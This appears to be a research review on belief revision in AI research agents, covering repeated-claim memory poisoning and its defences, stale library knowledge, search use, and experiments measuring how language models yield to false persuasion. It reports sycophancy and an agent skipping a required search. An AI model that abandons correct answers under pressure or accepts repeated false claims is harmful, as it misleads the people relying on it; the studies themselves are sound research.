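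An agent that counts copies of a message as independent evidence can overturn even a very secure belief. If five messages each have a likelihood ratio of 3, counting them as independent multiplies the odds by 243. For the fact with a hundred-year half-life, this would raise the probability that it had changed from 0.005 to 0.56, even though the agent had heard from only one person with relevant knowledge.

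Research agents often encounter several copies of the same claim. Several blog posts may paraphrase one announcement, and a subagent's report, the main agent's note on it and a later summary of that note may all come from one remark. Likewise, a supervisor who makes the same claim a third time without giving a new reason may be showing that she cares about it, but she has added little or no evidence that it is true.

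Singh tested a version of this problem in which an attacker repeats a false claim against four statements from trusted sources. A memory that follows the majority rejected the claim when the attacker stated it three times, but accepted it in every trial when the attacker stated it ten times. Singh's remedy is to set a ceiling on each statement's reliability based on the channel it came through. Confident wording can lower this ceiling but not raise it. With a ceiling of 0.2 for the attacker's channel, repeating the claim fifty times never succeeded.

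This defence works by counting each repetition slightly against the claim, not by recognising copies. In Singh's formula, with two possible values, a statement with a reliability of 0.2 is four times as likely to be false as true. The protection therefore disappears once the channel's reliability rises above about 0.55. The defence also blocks honest corrections. When a true correction came through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. An unknown source should usually count as uninformative, with a likelihood ratio near 1, unless there is reason to think it lies.

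The ceiling also failed when the false claim passed through a tool that the agent trusted, because the claim was then treated as being as reliable as the tool. Singh found that only a record tracing the claim back to its original source restored the protection. An agent also needs this kind of record to see that two reports come from the same person.

### What else has to change

Bayes' rule applies to one claim at a time, but accepting a claim can mean having to give up others. Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies how to make beliefs consistent again. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who introduced it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

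*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a textbook example in which someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. She must give up at least one of her three original beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

AGM has three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief, along with enough of the others that it no longer follows from what is left. Revision adds a belief and keeps the whole set consistent, and the standard way to build it combines the other two:

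K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

K is the agent's set of beliefs and p is the new belief. The agent first contracts K, removing beliefs until K no longer implies that p is false, and then adds p. It should give up as little as possible, starting with its least "entrenched" beliefs, which are those least useful in inquiry. If the agent heard only as gossip that John and Pedro are compatriots, it should give up that belief first.

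The theory doesn't address whether p deserves belief. According to *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021), belief revision treats the new information as correct beyond doubt and the old beliefs as possibly wrong or outdated. The AGM rule called Success requires the revised set of beliefs to include p. An agent that applied this rule to every incoming message would have perfect receptiveness and no resistance.

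According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Success is the most controversial of the basic rules for revision, and logicians have developed alternatives to it. In screened revision, the agent rejects any input that conflicts with certain core beliefs. In selective revision, the agent may accept only part of the input. Selective revision is useful when the agent's belief and the message are both wrong, because the agent can accept that model A has lost its lead without accepting that model B has taken it.

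### Correcting an error or recording a change

A belief can be false because it was wrong from the start or because the world has changed since it was formed. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that these cases need different rules. They used "revision" for learning more about a world that has stayed the same and "update" for recording a change in the world.

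In a standard example, a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone tells you there is a book on the table, you can conclude there is no magazine. If she instead tells you that somebody has since put a book there, you can't, because the magazine may have been there all along. One solution is to attach a time to every statement. "Either a book or a magazine" then holds at the first moment and "a book" at the second, so together they no longer rule out the magazine.

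How much of a research project an agent has to redo depends on whether its old belief was always wrong or became wrong later. Suppose it learns that its maths dataset contains wrong answers. If they were always there, every run that used the dataset is suspect. If the publisher introduced them in last week's release, earlier runs on the old release are still good. An agent that replaces "the dataset is clean" with "the dataset has errors", without recording when the errors appeared, can't tell which results to keep.

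Often the agent doesn't know which kind of case it faces. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) describes a warehouse agent that believes it is snowing on a certain road and expects delays, until a truck arrives on time. Either the truck got through the snow quickly or it never snowed. Boutilier's method ranks explanations by adding up how surprising the starting situation, the event and the outcome are. Suppose the agent gives a surprise score of 2 to a truck speeding through snow and 1 to a wrong forecast. The wrong forecast is the better explanation because it is less surprising, so the agent should also stop expecting the other trucks to be late.

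The same problem arises when code fails. The library may have changed, the agent may have misremembered the command, or the fault may lie elsewhere. In the Hanabi project, the agent wrongly blamed the new import.

### Keeping the reasons

Beliefs also depend on each other. An agent might plan to use batches of 64 problems because the lab's graphics cards can't hold more. If the lab gets new cards that can, the agent no longer has that reason for its plan. Chao and colleagues call this a propagated conflict.

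Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems, from 1979, handle such cases by recording the reasons for each belief and using them to determine which beliefs still have support. If the agent chose a batch size of 64 only because of the old cards, the system withdraws that choice when it withdraws the belief about the cards. If the agent also chose 64 to match published experiments, the system keeps the choice.

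To know when to change its mind, an agent needs a record of the reasons for its conclusions. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's belief about Smith is independent of his belief about the party, but Bob thinks she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to. An earlier summary that listed only their opinions would have shown no difference between them. Compaction that keeps an agent's decisions but drops the reasons for them removes the information that truth maintenance needs.

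### Where the ideals fail for language models

The AGM theory assumes an agent that already believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a useful but unrealistic idealisation, and people don't meet it either. A language model can have the note about new graphics cards and the note about batch size in the same context and never connect them. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is also computationally intractable in the worst case, so large systems have to use approximations, which may lose the theory's guarantees.

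More fundamentally, a language model has no list of beliefs from which to delete one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) examines attempts to change individual facts in a model and questions whether language models have editable beliefs at all. A correction in the context does not change the weights, so the old belief remains available and competes with the new one. In AGM terms, the agent performs expansion without contraction, which may have contributed to the relapse in the Hanabi project.

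A language model is also likely to entrench beliefs for the wrong reasons. In the theory, an agent protects the beliefs that matter most to its inquiries, but Almeida and Casals note that the theory offers little guidance on what should determine that ranking. A language model's firmest beliefs may be those that appeared most often in training, whether or not they are still true.

To apply Bayes' rule, an agent needs a half-life, a likelihood ratio and some idea of which sources are independent, and a model may have poor estimates of all three. It might also state a sensible probability and then ignore it when choosing what to do. A program outside the model can store dates and sources and do the arithmetic, but the model still has to recognise which stored facts a new message affects.

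## Experiments on outdated knowledge in the model's weights

Most experiments on outdated knowledge use programming libraries, because release histories record exactly when each fact changed. For example, PyTorch once solved least-squares problems with the function `torch.gels`. In August 2019 its developers deprecated that name (advised against using it and planned to eventually remove it) in favour of `torch.lstsq`, which they deprecated in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A model trained on public code was probably trained on all three names and has to choose one whenever it needs the function.

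### Why old facts persist

The usual explanation is that training data contains more text about the old tool than about its replacement. This is plausible but unproven. Developers often keep their training data private, so researchers have to estimate how much text covers each tool from public code or from the models' mistakes.

Training also doesn't sort facts by date. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) explains that training compresses code and documentation from many versions of a library into a single set of weights, with no explicit mechanism for keeping the versions apart. However, *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found a direction corresponding to time in models' internal representations. A model may therefore hold some information about when things happened and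 still not use it to decide which of two facts is current.

An outdated function often still runs, so no error alerts the model. Experiments have shown that models often fail to check whether a function is outdated in such cases. They haven't shown whether a model has some internal signal of doubt that it ignores.

### Deprecated functions in older models

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often models use a deprecated function instead of its replacement. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and replacements from eight Python libraries, and found 28,125 real pieces of code that used one or the other. They cut each piece off just before the function call and had seven models write the next line. The models are now old, and all except GPT-3.5 are small, with between 350 million and seven billion parameters.

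Among completions that used either the deprecated function or its replacement, 25% to 38% used the deprecated one. Only 9% to 23% of all completions used either function, so the deprecated one appeared in about 3% to 8% of the total.

The models used the old function in 70% to 90% of relevant completions when the code before the gap came from a program that used it, but in only 9% to 18% when that code came from a program that used the replacement. The models had evidently learned both names and mostly used the one that fitted the preceding code. A research agent that extends three-year-old code is therefore more likely to write outdated code than one that starts from an empty file.

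The relative amounts of old and new text do not explain these results well. Wang and colleagues found about twice as many programs using the replacements as using the deprecated functions. For SciPy, a library for scientific computing, the ratio was about six to one, yet the models still chose the old functions in roughly 30% to 50% of relevant completions. For scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the two counts were nearly equal, but the models chose the old functions less than 20% of the time. The counts come from a code search rather than the models' training data, so they can't rule out that the models favor whichever functions appeared more often in training.

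Similarity between the old and new usage may also matter. When PyTorch moved its linear-algebra functions to a new package, many kept the same arguments, so the surrounding code did little to help a model distinguish the old usage from the new. The rate for PyTorch was about 50% to 70%.

### Naming the version

Cipollone and colleagues tested thirteen newer models on about 124,000 items covering 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared stable functions, which stayed the same in every version, with evolving functions, which the developers added, removed or changed at some point. The models had no tools and could not reason before answering. The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the models.

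| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |

The gap has roughly halved since GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4 on evolving functions. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed further.

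One task repeated the gap-filling exercise with increasing amounts of help. The model first saw only the code, then also a description of what the missing function does, with the function's name removed, and finally the version number as well. The description raised scores by 10 to 20 points, but the version number added almost nothing. About five in six functions in this task were stable, so the version couldn't affect the right answer for them. But the version number hardly helped on evolving functions either. For three models tested on PyTorch, it added at most 1.6 points, or 2.8 when the models could reason first.

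*LibEvoBench* reports that documentation helps but version numbers don't. The documentation was a description that helped by making clear which function the programmer wanted. It didn't give the function's current name or arguments, so this result doesn't show that a manual can correct an outdated belief.

When models chose the wrong function, they mostly picked another valid one or invented one. Names from a different version seldom made up more than about 1% of answers. Outdated arguments were more common. When models had to list a changed function's arguments from memory, about 4% to 14% of those they listed belonged to another version. The gap between stable and evolving functions therefore arises both because models don't know new facts and because they recall old ones, though the lack of new knowledge probably accounts for more of it.

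A model's knowledge cutoff explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every library version in the test. Their scores on evolving functions still fell as the releases got newer, while their scores on stable functions stayed level. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how much code using a version existed at the time of training. These results are the best evidence here that quantity matters, though they are indirect. Recently added functions may also be more specialised than older ones, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

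### Supplying the documentation

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the new facts directly into the context. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and tested eleven models whose training data ended earlier, including CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o mini. Each model had to write a working example of the changed function. In one condition it received a short note describing the change, and in another it also received the function's full documentation.

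With the note alone, 75% of the examples made some use of the change, and 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. When the models also had to reason step by step and then check their own code against the documentation, the share that ran rose to about 74%. The self-check accounted for most of this gain.

Changes to existing functions were the hardest to handle. Even with documentation, only 58% of the examples that adopted such a change ran, compared with 77% for deprecated functions with a recommended replacement. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change, such as a renamed argument, conflicts more strongly with what the model has learned. This is consistent with *LibEvoBench*, where outdated arguments were more common than outdated names.

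But old knowledge didn't cause most of the remaining failures. Among the examples that ignored the change even under the best conditions, 16% used only the old function and 42% left out what the update required. Among those that adopted the change but didn't run, wrong arguments were the most common identified cause, at 27%. These models were weak programmers by current standards, and a stronger one might do much better with the same documentation.

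### When the context wins

Earlier research on conflicts between a model's weights and its context seems mixed. Ashik and colleagues cite work showing that clearly structured context can strongly influence a model's answer even when the context contradicts what the model has learned. They also cite studies in which models couldn't fully suppress their old knowledge when told to.

Both results are possible because a model produces each word from both its weights and its context, and some kinds of context point to the answer more directly. Code written in an older style makes the old function more likely because the two often appeared together in training. Documentation can contain the exact name and arguments, which the model only has to copy. A version number helps only if the model has learned which form belongs to which version. This explanation is an interpretation of the experiments,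 which didn't compare all these kinds of context on the same models.

Wang and colleagues tried two repairs, and both results fit the same account. In the first, a program replaced the deprecated function name whenever a model wrote it, then let the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85% of cases in the models they could modify. In the second, they added a prompt directing the model to the new function and had it try again, but this worked too poorly to recommend.

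The same model can also look up to date in one task and outdated in another. When GPT-4.1 wrote real code using PyTorch functions that had changed, about 96% of the arguments it wrote were valid for the version in question. When it had to list all the arguments of such functions, only 62% were valid. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 87%. Code usually needs only a few of a function's arguments, so a model can leave out the ones it is unsure of.

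### Searching for what the model already believes

An agent with web access can look up what its model doesn't know. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether agents use search this way or mainly to confirm what they already believe. It starts with BrowseComp, a popular set of questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. Other models scored lower, but all answered a substantial share. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, although a model with broad general knowledge could also work out many of them.

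The researchers then gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models' average score fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% without search. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as evidence that agents use search as a "confirmation channel" for their own guesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that used search only for confirmation could have kept its original guess. These agents showed poor resistance, in the previous section's sense, because they gave up many correct answers when they found no support or found misleading documents, which the researchers had left in place.

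The search records are more direct evidence. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved, and this share grew as the search went on. This isn't always a fault, since people also search by testing guesses. More worryingly, when the agents retrieved a document supporting the right answer, they used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

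To prevent agents from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the preceding 90 days. They took the facts from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities, and left out widely reported events. One question describes a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of an older, similar flaw whose severity score was 0.7 points higher. The answer is 2020, but an agent can't identify the older flaw without finding the new one. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) takes a similar approach with 800 automatically generated questions, and replaces them as they become too widely known.

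Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of the LiveBrowseComp questions. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops of about 14 to 36 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% to 43.2%, while DeepSeek v3.2, which had the lowest BrowseComp score, fell from 51.4% to 37.6%.

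The new questions don't seem harder for people. In a separate trial, human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and spent about as long on each set. This supports the view that agents score lower on the new questions because they can no longer rely on memory. But the new facts are obscure as well as recent, so the drop in scores doesn't measure the effect of recency alone.

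LiveBrowseComp also provides little evidence about stale beliefs in the strict sense, because a model has no old answer to a question about an event like last month's earthquake. It does have an old answer about which small language model is best, and LiveBrowseComp doesn't test whether having such an answer makes an agent search less carefully.

### Search tools with a date limit

Xian and colleagues gave agents search results that could be older than the model's own knowledge, the reverse of the usual problem. They took abstracts of well-known scientific breakthroughs published between 2000 and 2024 and hid half or three quarters of the words. An agent had to fill the gaps using Google searches limited to results up to a set date, which could fall before or after the paper's publication. The researchers scored each reconstruction by how close its meaning was to the original, with 1 for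 identical meaning. An abstract with half its words hidden scored about 0.66 before the agent filled any gaps.

On 2015 papers with half the words hidden, GPT-3.5 scored 0.66 to 0.78 and GPT-4o scored 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the date limit. The choice of model mattered more than the date limit, which affected the stronger model less. With three quarters of the words hidden, GPT-4o's scores varied more, from 0.80 to 0.86.

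One abstract concerned the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans whose discovery became widely known in 2010. When the search tool covered only material from before 2008, it returned nothing useful. The agent reasoned that the discovery must have come later, so it completed the text from its own knowledge. This was a sensible response, unlike that of the agents in the BrowseComp experiment with missing evidence, who would have done better to trust their memory.

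Xian and colleagues also let agents choose among search tools that each covered a different year, with or without instructions to reason step by step about which tool was relevant. The instructions raised GPT-4-turbo's similarity scores in all four comparisons, in one case from 0.78 to 0.86, but lowered GPT-3.5's in all four, in one case from 0.79 to 0.61. Explicit reasoning about dates therefore seems to help only if the model reasons well enough, though both models are now old. The abstracts were probably also in the models' training data, so the scores partly reflect memory rather than skilful use of search.

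Reasoning also helps newer models, but it doesn't give them the missing facts. When Cipollone and colleagues repeated their PyTorch tests with reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1's gap between stable and evolving functions still grew from 5.2 points in the oldest release to 21.7 in the newest, compared with 7.5 to 24.8 without reasoning.

### What search access repairs

Search supplies facts a model has never learned, as the LiveBrowseComp scores show, but only if the agent uses it. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool on 16,444 PyTorch tasks. Every prompt included the version number, and the model could reason before answering. It never searched, although it had chosen the wrong function in about a fifth of such tasks without reasoning or tools. The instructions told it to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching. Still, the agent in the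 Hanabi project skipped a search its instructions explicitly required.

Results from an earlier search can also go out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) finds that agents' decisions about when to use a tool don't properly reflect how much time has passed. An agent could therefore rely on a page it retrieved last week when it should retrieve it again.

An agent that does search can still write its outdated belief into the query, for example by naming last year's best small model. Training can improve queries somewhat. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) trained a legal research agent with rewards for its results, without teaching it how to write queries. In tests that resembled its training, the agent made 502 queries that mentioned a time, compared with 97 to 227 for other agents built on the same model. Its temporal consistency also improved by 58% to 80%. Legal questions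 often depend on the law in force on a certain date, so the habit of mentioning a time may not carry over to fields where the importance of dates is less obvious.

Even when a good query retrieves the new fact, the agent may overlook it or apply it wrongly. Running code in the exact software version the project uses catches changes that cause an error, but an outdated choice of model or dataset doesn't cause an error. A research system should therefore require a search whenever a decision depends on the kind of fact that changes quickly, regardless of the model's confidence in it.

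## Experiments on persuasion in conversation

Unlike documentation, which only gives a model new information, a person in a conversation can press it to agree by insisting, repeating herself or claiming authority. To measure how models respond, researchers ask them questions with known answers and then argue with the models. Most are quiz questions, far simpler than research decisions, and other experiments are needed to test whether a changed opinion carries over into later work. But while case studies can only illustrate resistance and receptiveness to persuasion, researchers can measure both by running thousands of these trials.

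### Three rounds of true or false persuasion

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured both with a test called DuET-PD. Its multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects such as physics and law, and SALAD-Bench, which presents harmful or risky requests where the right answer is the safe one. Nine models answered 1,122 questions, and the researchers set aside a similar number for training.

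Each conversation started from the model's own answer. Over three rounds, the researchers argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. GPT-4o-mini picked the most plausible wrong option and wrote most of the arguments. After each round, the researchers asked the original question again, but left this check out of the conversation history so that it couldn't influence the next round.

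The table gives resistance to false persuasion and receptiveness to true persuasion after the third round, in percent.

| Model | Knowledge: resistance | Knowledge: receptiveness | Safety: resistance | Safety: receptiveness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 85.3 | 87.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 98.7 | 5.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.8 | 98.3 | 19.4 | 90.5 |
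| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 97.6 | 24.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 32.3 | 85.0 | 55.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 16.9 | 94.5 | 33.5 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 26.7 | 88.0 | 54.4 | 28.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.2 | 95.2 | 73.4 | 61.1 |

GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly at first and 27.32% after three rounds of false persuasion. True persuasion instead raised its accuracy to 93.52%. By Tan and colleagues' formula, GPT-4o kept 48.92% of its initially correct answers under false persuasion. At one point they give this share as 27.32%, but that is its accuracy across all the questions.

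Resistance and receptiveness add up to 100 for a model that can't tell true challenges from false ones. On knowledge questions, they add up to 102 for Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted nearly every challenge, and 134 for GPT-4o. On safety questions, the total is below 100 for five of the seven open models, which means they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

Even a total well above 100 doesn't prove that a model weighed the arguments, because a model that changed its answer whenever it was unsure would also score above 100. The false messages concerned questions the model had answered correctly, while the true ones concerned questions it had got wrong, and it was presumably less sure of its wrong answers.

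Tan and colleagues see a trade-off in which more capable models rely on their own knowledge and become stubborn. GPT-4o's low receptiveness on safety questions fits this, but that result comes from only about 70 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The knowledge results fit less well, because Qwen2-7B was slightly less receptive than GPT-4o despite having much less knowledge. The trade-off may therefore depend more on how developers trained each model than on its capability.

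### Assertion and argument

The researchers tried seven kinds of message. One only stated which answer was correct. Each of the other six added a logical argument, evidence, a reference to an expert or an authority, or an appeal to positive or negative emotions.

A bare statement overturned 76% of the seven open models' right answers across both collections. None of the additions did better, and emotional appeals did worse, at about 66%. The two OpenAI models responded more to elaboration. A bare statement overturned 32% of their right answers and corrected 78% of their wrong ones, and adding supposed evidence raised these figures to 41% and 86%. The gain was about as large for false claims as for true ones, so the supposed evidence made these models more compliant but no better at telling right from wrong.

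The messages arguing for right and wrong answers were hard to tell apart. One question asked what kind of variable a functional analysis, a method in behavioural psychology, identifies. The arguments for the right answer included endorsements from a Dr Jane Smith and the American Psychological Association, while the wrong answer was endorsed by a Dr John Smith and the same association. A model that couldn't look anything up could separate them only by what it already knew about the method. An agent with web access could at least check whether either Dr Smith exists.

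### Advice from a second model

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, told models how reliable a speaker was, which DuET-PD did not do. They could therefore compare each change of mind with the one that Bayes' rule prescribes.

A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers then told it that another language model, which was fictitious and had a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. In some trials they blanked out the other model's answer. The model could see its own first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned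 to the two options. Most of the results concern Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in every condition.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 39.2% of trials with the first answer visible and in 85.0% with it hidden. When Gemma saw its own answer but no advice, it never switched, and its confidence rose although it had learned nothing new. On a scale from 0 to 1, seeing the answer raised its confidence by an average of 0.21. They call this a choice-supportive bias.

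The adviser's disagreement also had too strong an effect, but in the opposite direction. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants when the adviser disagreed, and 1.10 times as much when the adviser agreed.

The confidence levels at which Gemma switched also show this. With two options, an agent should switch to the adviser's answer only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not until its confidence reached 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60% and 96% for one with 70%. An adviser no better than a coin toss could therefore overturn an answer in which Gemma had 75% confidence.

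### How a model can be stubborn and suggestible

A model can be overconfident and also over-react to criticism because the two have different triggers. Its own earlier answer raises its confidence, while disagreement lowers it too much. Which effect prevails depends on what is in the context.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and an adviser with an accuracy of 70% disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.63, and it should keep its answer. If it can't see that answer and over-reacts by the average amount, its confidence falls to about 0.37 and it switches. If it can see the answer, the over-reaction is somewhat smaller, about twice the correct change, and the boost of 0.21 leaves its confidence at about 0.67. This is close to the correct 0.63 only because the over-reaction and the boost nearly cancel out. In the actual trials with opposing advice, Gemma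 was far too unsure of its answer when the answer was hidden and slightly too sure when it was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the choice-supportive bias. The first was that the model simply copies its earlier answer. They asked it to pick the even number from a pair, then inserted the wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was still using the question rather than just copying. The second was that text in the context outweighs knowledge in the weights. They tested this with invented cities whose latitudes were all given in the context, and the bias remained. The third was that the model favors its own answers. When they attributed the first answer to another model, the bias disappeared: the model switched in 33.2% of trials when that answer was visible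 and 31.3% when it wasn't.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. The two biases explained Gemma's behaviour on school maths problems too, which makes it less likely that they are specific to questions about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues' 2026 version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports the same two biases.

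This suggests an easy precaution for research agents, which is to give an agent's earlier conclusions to a fresh copy of the model and present them as somebody else's. Those conclusions usually stay in the agent's context as its own words. The fresh copy should be more likely to revise them, although it may then abandon them too easily at the next objection. Nobody has tested this on long projects.

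### Persuasion strategies and stated confidence

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested several persuasion strategies on language models. They also tested whether asking a model how sure it is makes it harder to persuade. They cite psychological research which found that people who repeatedly state an attitude tend to hold it more firmly.

The 1,236 yes-or-no questions covered general facts, medical research and whether a message was hateful. Six models faced up to four rounds of persuasion towards a wrong answer. The score is the share of questions on which a model had not been misled by the end. It differs slightly from resistance because questions the model got wrong from the start count in its favour. Averaged over the three subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.7%, Qwen 2.5-7B 49.3%, Qwen 2.5-72B 32.5%, Llama 3.3-70B 21.7%, Mistral 7B 19.7% and Llama 3.2-3B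 3.5%.

The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one overall, though slightly better on general facts, so a model's size is a poor predictor of how well it resists persuasion. A model's score on one test is also a poor predictor of its score on another. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0% on general facts here but kept only 28.7% of its right answers on the knowledge questions in DuET-PD. Huang and colleagues had removed every question on which GPT-4o was less than 95% confident, so the rest were probably much easier.

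No strategy worked on every model. A system prompt that gave GPT-4o-mini low self-esteem lowered its score by 19 points on average. Presenting the speaker as a supervisor made Mistral 7B harder to mislead, raising its score on general facts from 8.9% to 27.4%. Polite wording raised Llama 3.2-3B's score on general facts from 4.3% to 23.5%.

When the models had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer, their average score fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini lost 18.7 points on average, and Qwen 2.5-72B did worse under every strategy. Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B mostly improved. Huang and colleagues offer three explanations without testing them: stating confidence may bring out doubts that would otherwise have no effect, the stated number may have little connection to what the model believes, or the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep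 its answer.

A model's stated confidence tended to decline over several rounds before the model changed its answer, so a system could use such a decline as a warning. However, asking a model for its confidence can itself weaken its resistance. Reading the model's probabilities directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires access from the developer. Kumaran (2026) also argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence depends more on a model's commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

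### Fifty repetitions of a false statement

A supervisor may make the same claim many times over a long project. Marvin Slepian, a cardiologist at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues studied an extreme version of this. Kelley describes their work in the university's release, *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. They tested seven models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5.

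In one experiment, researchers wrote 100 false statements, from "cheese is green" to the more plausible claim that coffee stunts growth, and repeated each up to 50 times in one conversation. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* reports that GPT-3.5 affirmed the statement in 12.3% of its responses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so in less than 1%. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-3.5 accepted three of the statements at first and 18 after 50 repetitions.

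A second experiment used 33 prompts that escalated from calm disagreement to insults. Most models agreed less often than under plain repetition, and GPT-3.5's rate fell to 2.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, but its replies were often sarcastic, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether they were meant literally.

The team identified four ways in which models failed to affirm the facts. The release gives the example of "reverberation", in which a model alternates between accepting and rejecting the same statement within a conversation. An agent that does this could decide differently depending on when in the conversation it has to act, and a single check of its opinion could miss the problem.

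The researchers then showed the models the responses in which they had affirmed a falsehood and asked them to reconsider. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs, Llama-3-70B corrected 96%, and GPT-3.5 corrected 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors. The high correction rates suggest that many of the models still had the right information after affirming the falsehoods. The rates don't measure receptiveness to new facts, since the models already had most of the information they needed.

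GPT-4o's resistance looks almost perfect here but weak in DuET-PD, most likely because GPT-4o has a firm answer on whether cheese is green but is often uncertain about questions in professional subjects. The more ambiguous statements made up 18% of the Arizona list but 23.4% of the affirmations, which is consistent with this explanation. A research agent works mostly on questions without a settled answer, so the DuET-PD result is probably more relevant.

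### Why models give way

The most common explanation is that developers train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, so it learns to agree if they prefer agreement. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such training can increase sycophancy. Tan and colleagues report that three newer open models gave up correct answers on safety questions more often than their predecessors. The rate rose from 44% to 75% for Qwen, from 46% to 67% for Mistral and from 81% to 94% for Llama.

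This evidence is indirect because the newer versions differ from the old ones in more than their training on approval, and none of the experiments compares the same model before and after such training. Kumaran and colleagues propose testing models that never had it. They also point out that sycophancy alone doesn't explain their results, because a sycophantic model should give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. Gemma gave too much weight only to disagreement, and it was less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible to it.

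Deference to the most recent message might contribute to these results, but it can't explain why models respond differently to equally recent messages. Models do change their answers after a new message, and the first message in DuET-PD had the largest effect. But the adviser's agreement was as recent as its disagreement, and Gemma gave the agreement almost exactly the right weight. In the Arizona experiment, the latest message always supported the falsehood, yet most models agreed less when it became more forceful.

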